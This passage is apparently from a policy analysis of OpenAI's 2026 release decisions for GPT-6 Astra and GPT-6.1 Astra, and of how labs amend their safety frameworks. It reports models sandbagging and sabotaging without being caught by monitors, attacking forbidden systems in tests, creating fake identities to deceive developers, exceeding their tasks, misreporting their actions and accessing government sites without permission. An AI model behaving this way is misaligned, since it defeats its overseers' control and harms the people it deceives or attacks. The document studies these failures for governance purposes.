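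For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that average rate, an attacker with five independent tries would still get past the refusals about 36% of the time, so OpenAI also relies on filters and on watching suspicious accounts. The company reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model.

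OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days.

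OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same general test it uses for models at the High level. So the company slowed down because of a fairly exact threshold, then sped up again after judging that its own work met an open standard.

OpenAI's findings give reason to doubt that the work was finished. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring was one of the main safeguards for release.

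Less than four weeks after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in the real world, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

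These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, but the framework didn't require it to wait for their results before release. A Critical standard written in 2025 could have included that requirement at a time when it wouldn't have delayed any particular launch.

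### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unlisted fault

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of staying within its authorised task and another of reporting what it had done. It tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

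News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Both descriptions are roughly right, because the company said it would keep using the same base model for later versions.

None of the three tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework covers dishonesty or exceeding instructions. The closest entry is a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", which mentions deception. If a model that tends to deceive also reaches the High or Critical level in a tracked category, OpenAI requires the case for its safeguards to hold up despite the deception.

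The framework might have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra by this route, since the model was presumably about as good at hacking as its predecessor. But OpenAI allows several kinds of argument that a model won't escape human control. One is that the model shows very little sign of deception, and another is that reliable monitoring would catch it in time. A company that wanted to launch the model could have dropped the first argument and relied on the second. Nothing in the framework clearly required OpenAI to hold the model back.

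It would also have been hard to write a good trigger for this fault in advance. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A model that gives up at the first locked folder never exceeds its instructions, so a limit only on overstepping would favour a useless model. A drafter could set two limits, such as overstepping in at most 1% of tasks and finishing at least 80% of them. But nobody knows which numbers are sensible until people have used such models for a while.

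#### Who decided?

OpenAI hasn't disclosed who decided to hold the model back. Jain explained the decision to the press, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the concerns to the company's researchers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may have recommended the delay, management may have decided on it without SAG, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have used its power to halt a release. Management normally has the final say under the framework, so managers probably at least agreed.

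The case is therefore good evidence that people can catch a fault that isn't on any list, but very weak evidence that a safety body could have stopped managers who wanted to go ahead, because as far as outsiders know, the managers in this case did not want to go ahead.

OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Because the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, holding back an update cost it less than holding back a new generation would have. But the decision still had a commercial cost, since the announcement came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic.

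This may not have been purely a judgement, since the "bar" that Jain mentioned could have been a score. In August, OpenAI had started requiring stronger evidence of alignment during training, and Astra models had to pass alignment tests before wide use inside the company. If a similar test stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had written a new threshold within weeks of discovering that it needed one, without changing its framework.

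Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to make it, since competitors might choose differently. This is mainly an argument for regulation, but it also applies within a company, because later managers might choose differently and could drop an unwritten practice without having to amend anything.

### Who may change the text

People can adapt a rule to new capabilities only by amending it, so a precise veto depends much more on the power to amend than a broad one does. The Delaney Clause was very hard to amend, while labs can amend their own policies very easily.

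| Text | Who can change it | How quickly | Must a safety body consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Congress | 38 years for pesticides | No, and the FDA can't change it alone |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Management, after the SAG makes a recommendation | At any time, with a review at least once a year | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The company, through a process that its legal department runs | At any time, with publication within 30 days | No |
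| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five new versions between February and July 2026 | No, beyond the consultation |

Easy amendment lets a company respond quickly to a new danger, but it also lets the company drop an old one.

#### How persuasion left the list

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the risks. A model would reach the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest, according to the definition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

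OpenAI gave several reasons. It thought many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and its other policies already banned using its products to manipulate political views. It also wrote that the risks of persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm.

These reasons have some merit, because persuasion usually does harm gradually and through many people, which makes it hard to tell which model caused what. But OpenAI introduced its five criteria for tracked risks in the same version that removed persuasion, so failing them isn't much of an independent reason for dropping it.

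Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with parts of the problem but thinks the company still has to deal with its own part. He also reports that OpenAI's o3 model, when it evaluated the argument for removal, recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the suggestion was a natural compromise. OpenAI made the same compromise for nuclear risks by moving them to the research list, but it removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

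As a result, extraordinary persuasive ability is no longer, by itself, a reason for the SAG to review a launch. OpenAI said it would continue to study the ability and investigate misuse, but neither activity delays a release. The published text doesn't include the SAG's view of the change.

The company had removed its coverage of manipulation, but an outside law led it to restore part of that coverage thirteen months later in the Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the EU's Code of Practice.

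#### Making some changes harder than others

Companies should sometimes remove dangers from the list their safety body reviews. If the list can only grow, reviewers will eventually spend their time on dangers that turned out to be minor. But a company can set different rules for adding dangers and for removing them.

A company should be able to tighten safeguards quickly, without waiting for a committee vote. On the day OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Its framework also lets the SAG fast-track its review of a rapidly developing risk.

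Loosening the rules could require the safety body's consent and published reasons, and the change could apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. Under such a clause, OpenAI could still have removed persuasion in 2025, but it would have had to convince its safety body. If a model scored 65% on the hacking tasks, a manager couldn't get it through by raising the limit to 70%, because the new limit would apply only to later models.

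However, management will hesitate to add a danger to the list if it knows that the entry will be hard to remove, much as the EPA avoided listing air pollutants that it would then have had to regulate. A company could reduce this problem with provisional entries, which lapse after a year unless the committee renews them, like the expiring limit in the mixed wording.

A safety body might also keep an outdated rule because nobody ever blames it for being too strict. The full board should therefore be able to overrule the safety body on amendments, by the same published vote the board would need to release a blocked model.

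Whose consent a company requires matters more than the exact procedure. Since management appoints the SAG, requiring its agreement would add little. The SSC would be a better choice, although its part-time directors would need help to judge technical changes. Approval by the ordinary board may not be enough. Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its policy, yet in February 2026 it dropped most of its promise to pause.

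Even a good amendment procedure comes too late for the first model with a new fault. People have to notice the problem, understand it and agree on wording, and the model may be due for release the following week. A company that relies on listed triggers therefore also needs someone with the power to delay that model's release until the list is amended. At OpenAI the SSC can probably do this, since a model that deceives its users falls under almost any reading of "safety and security".
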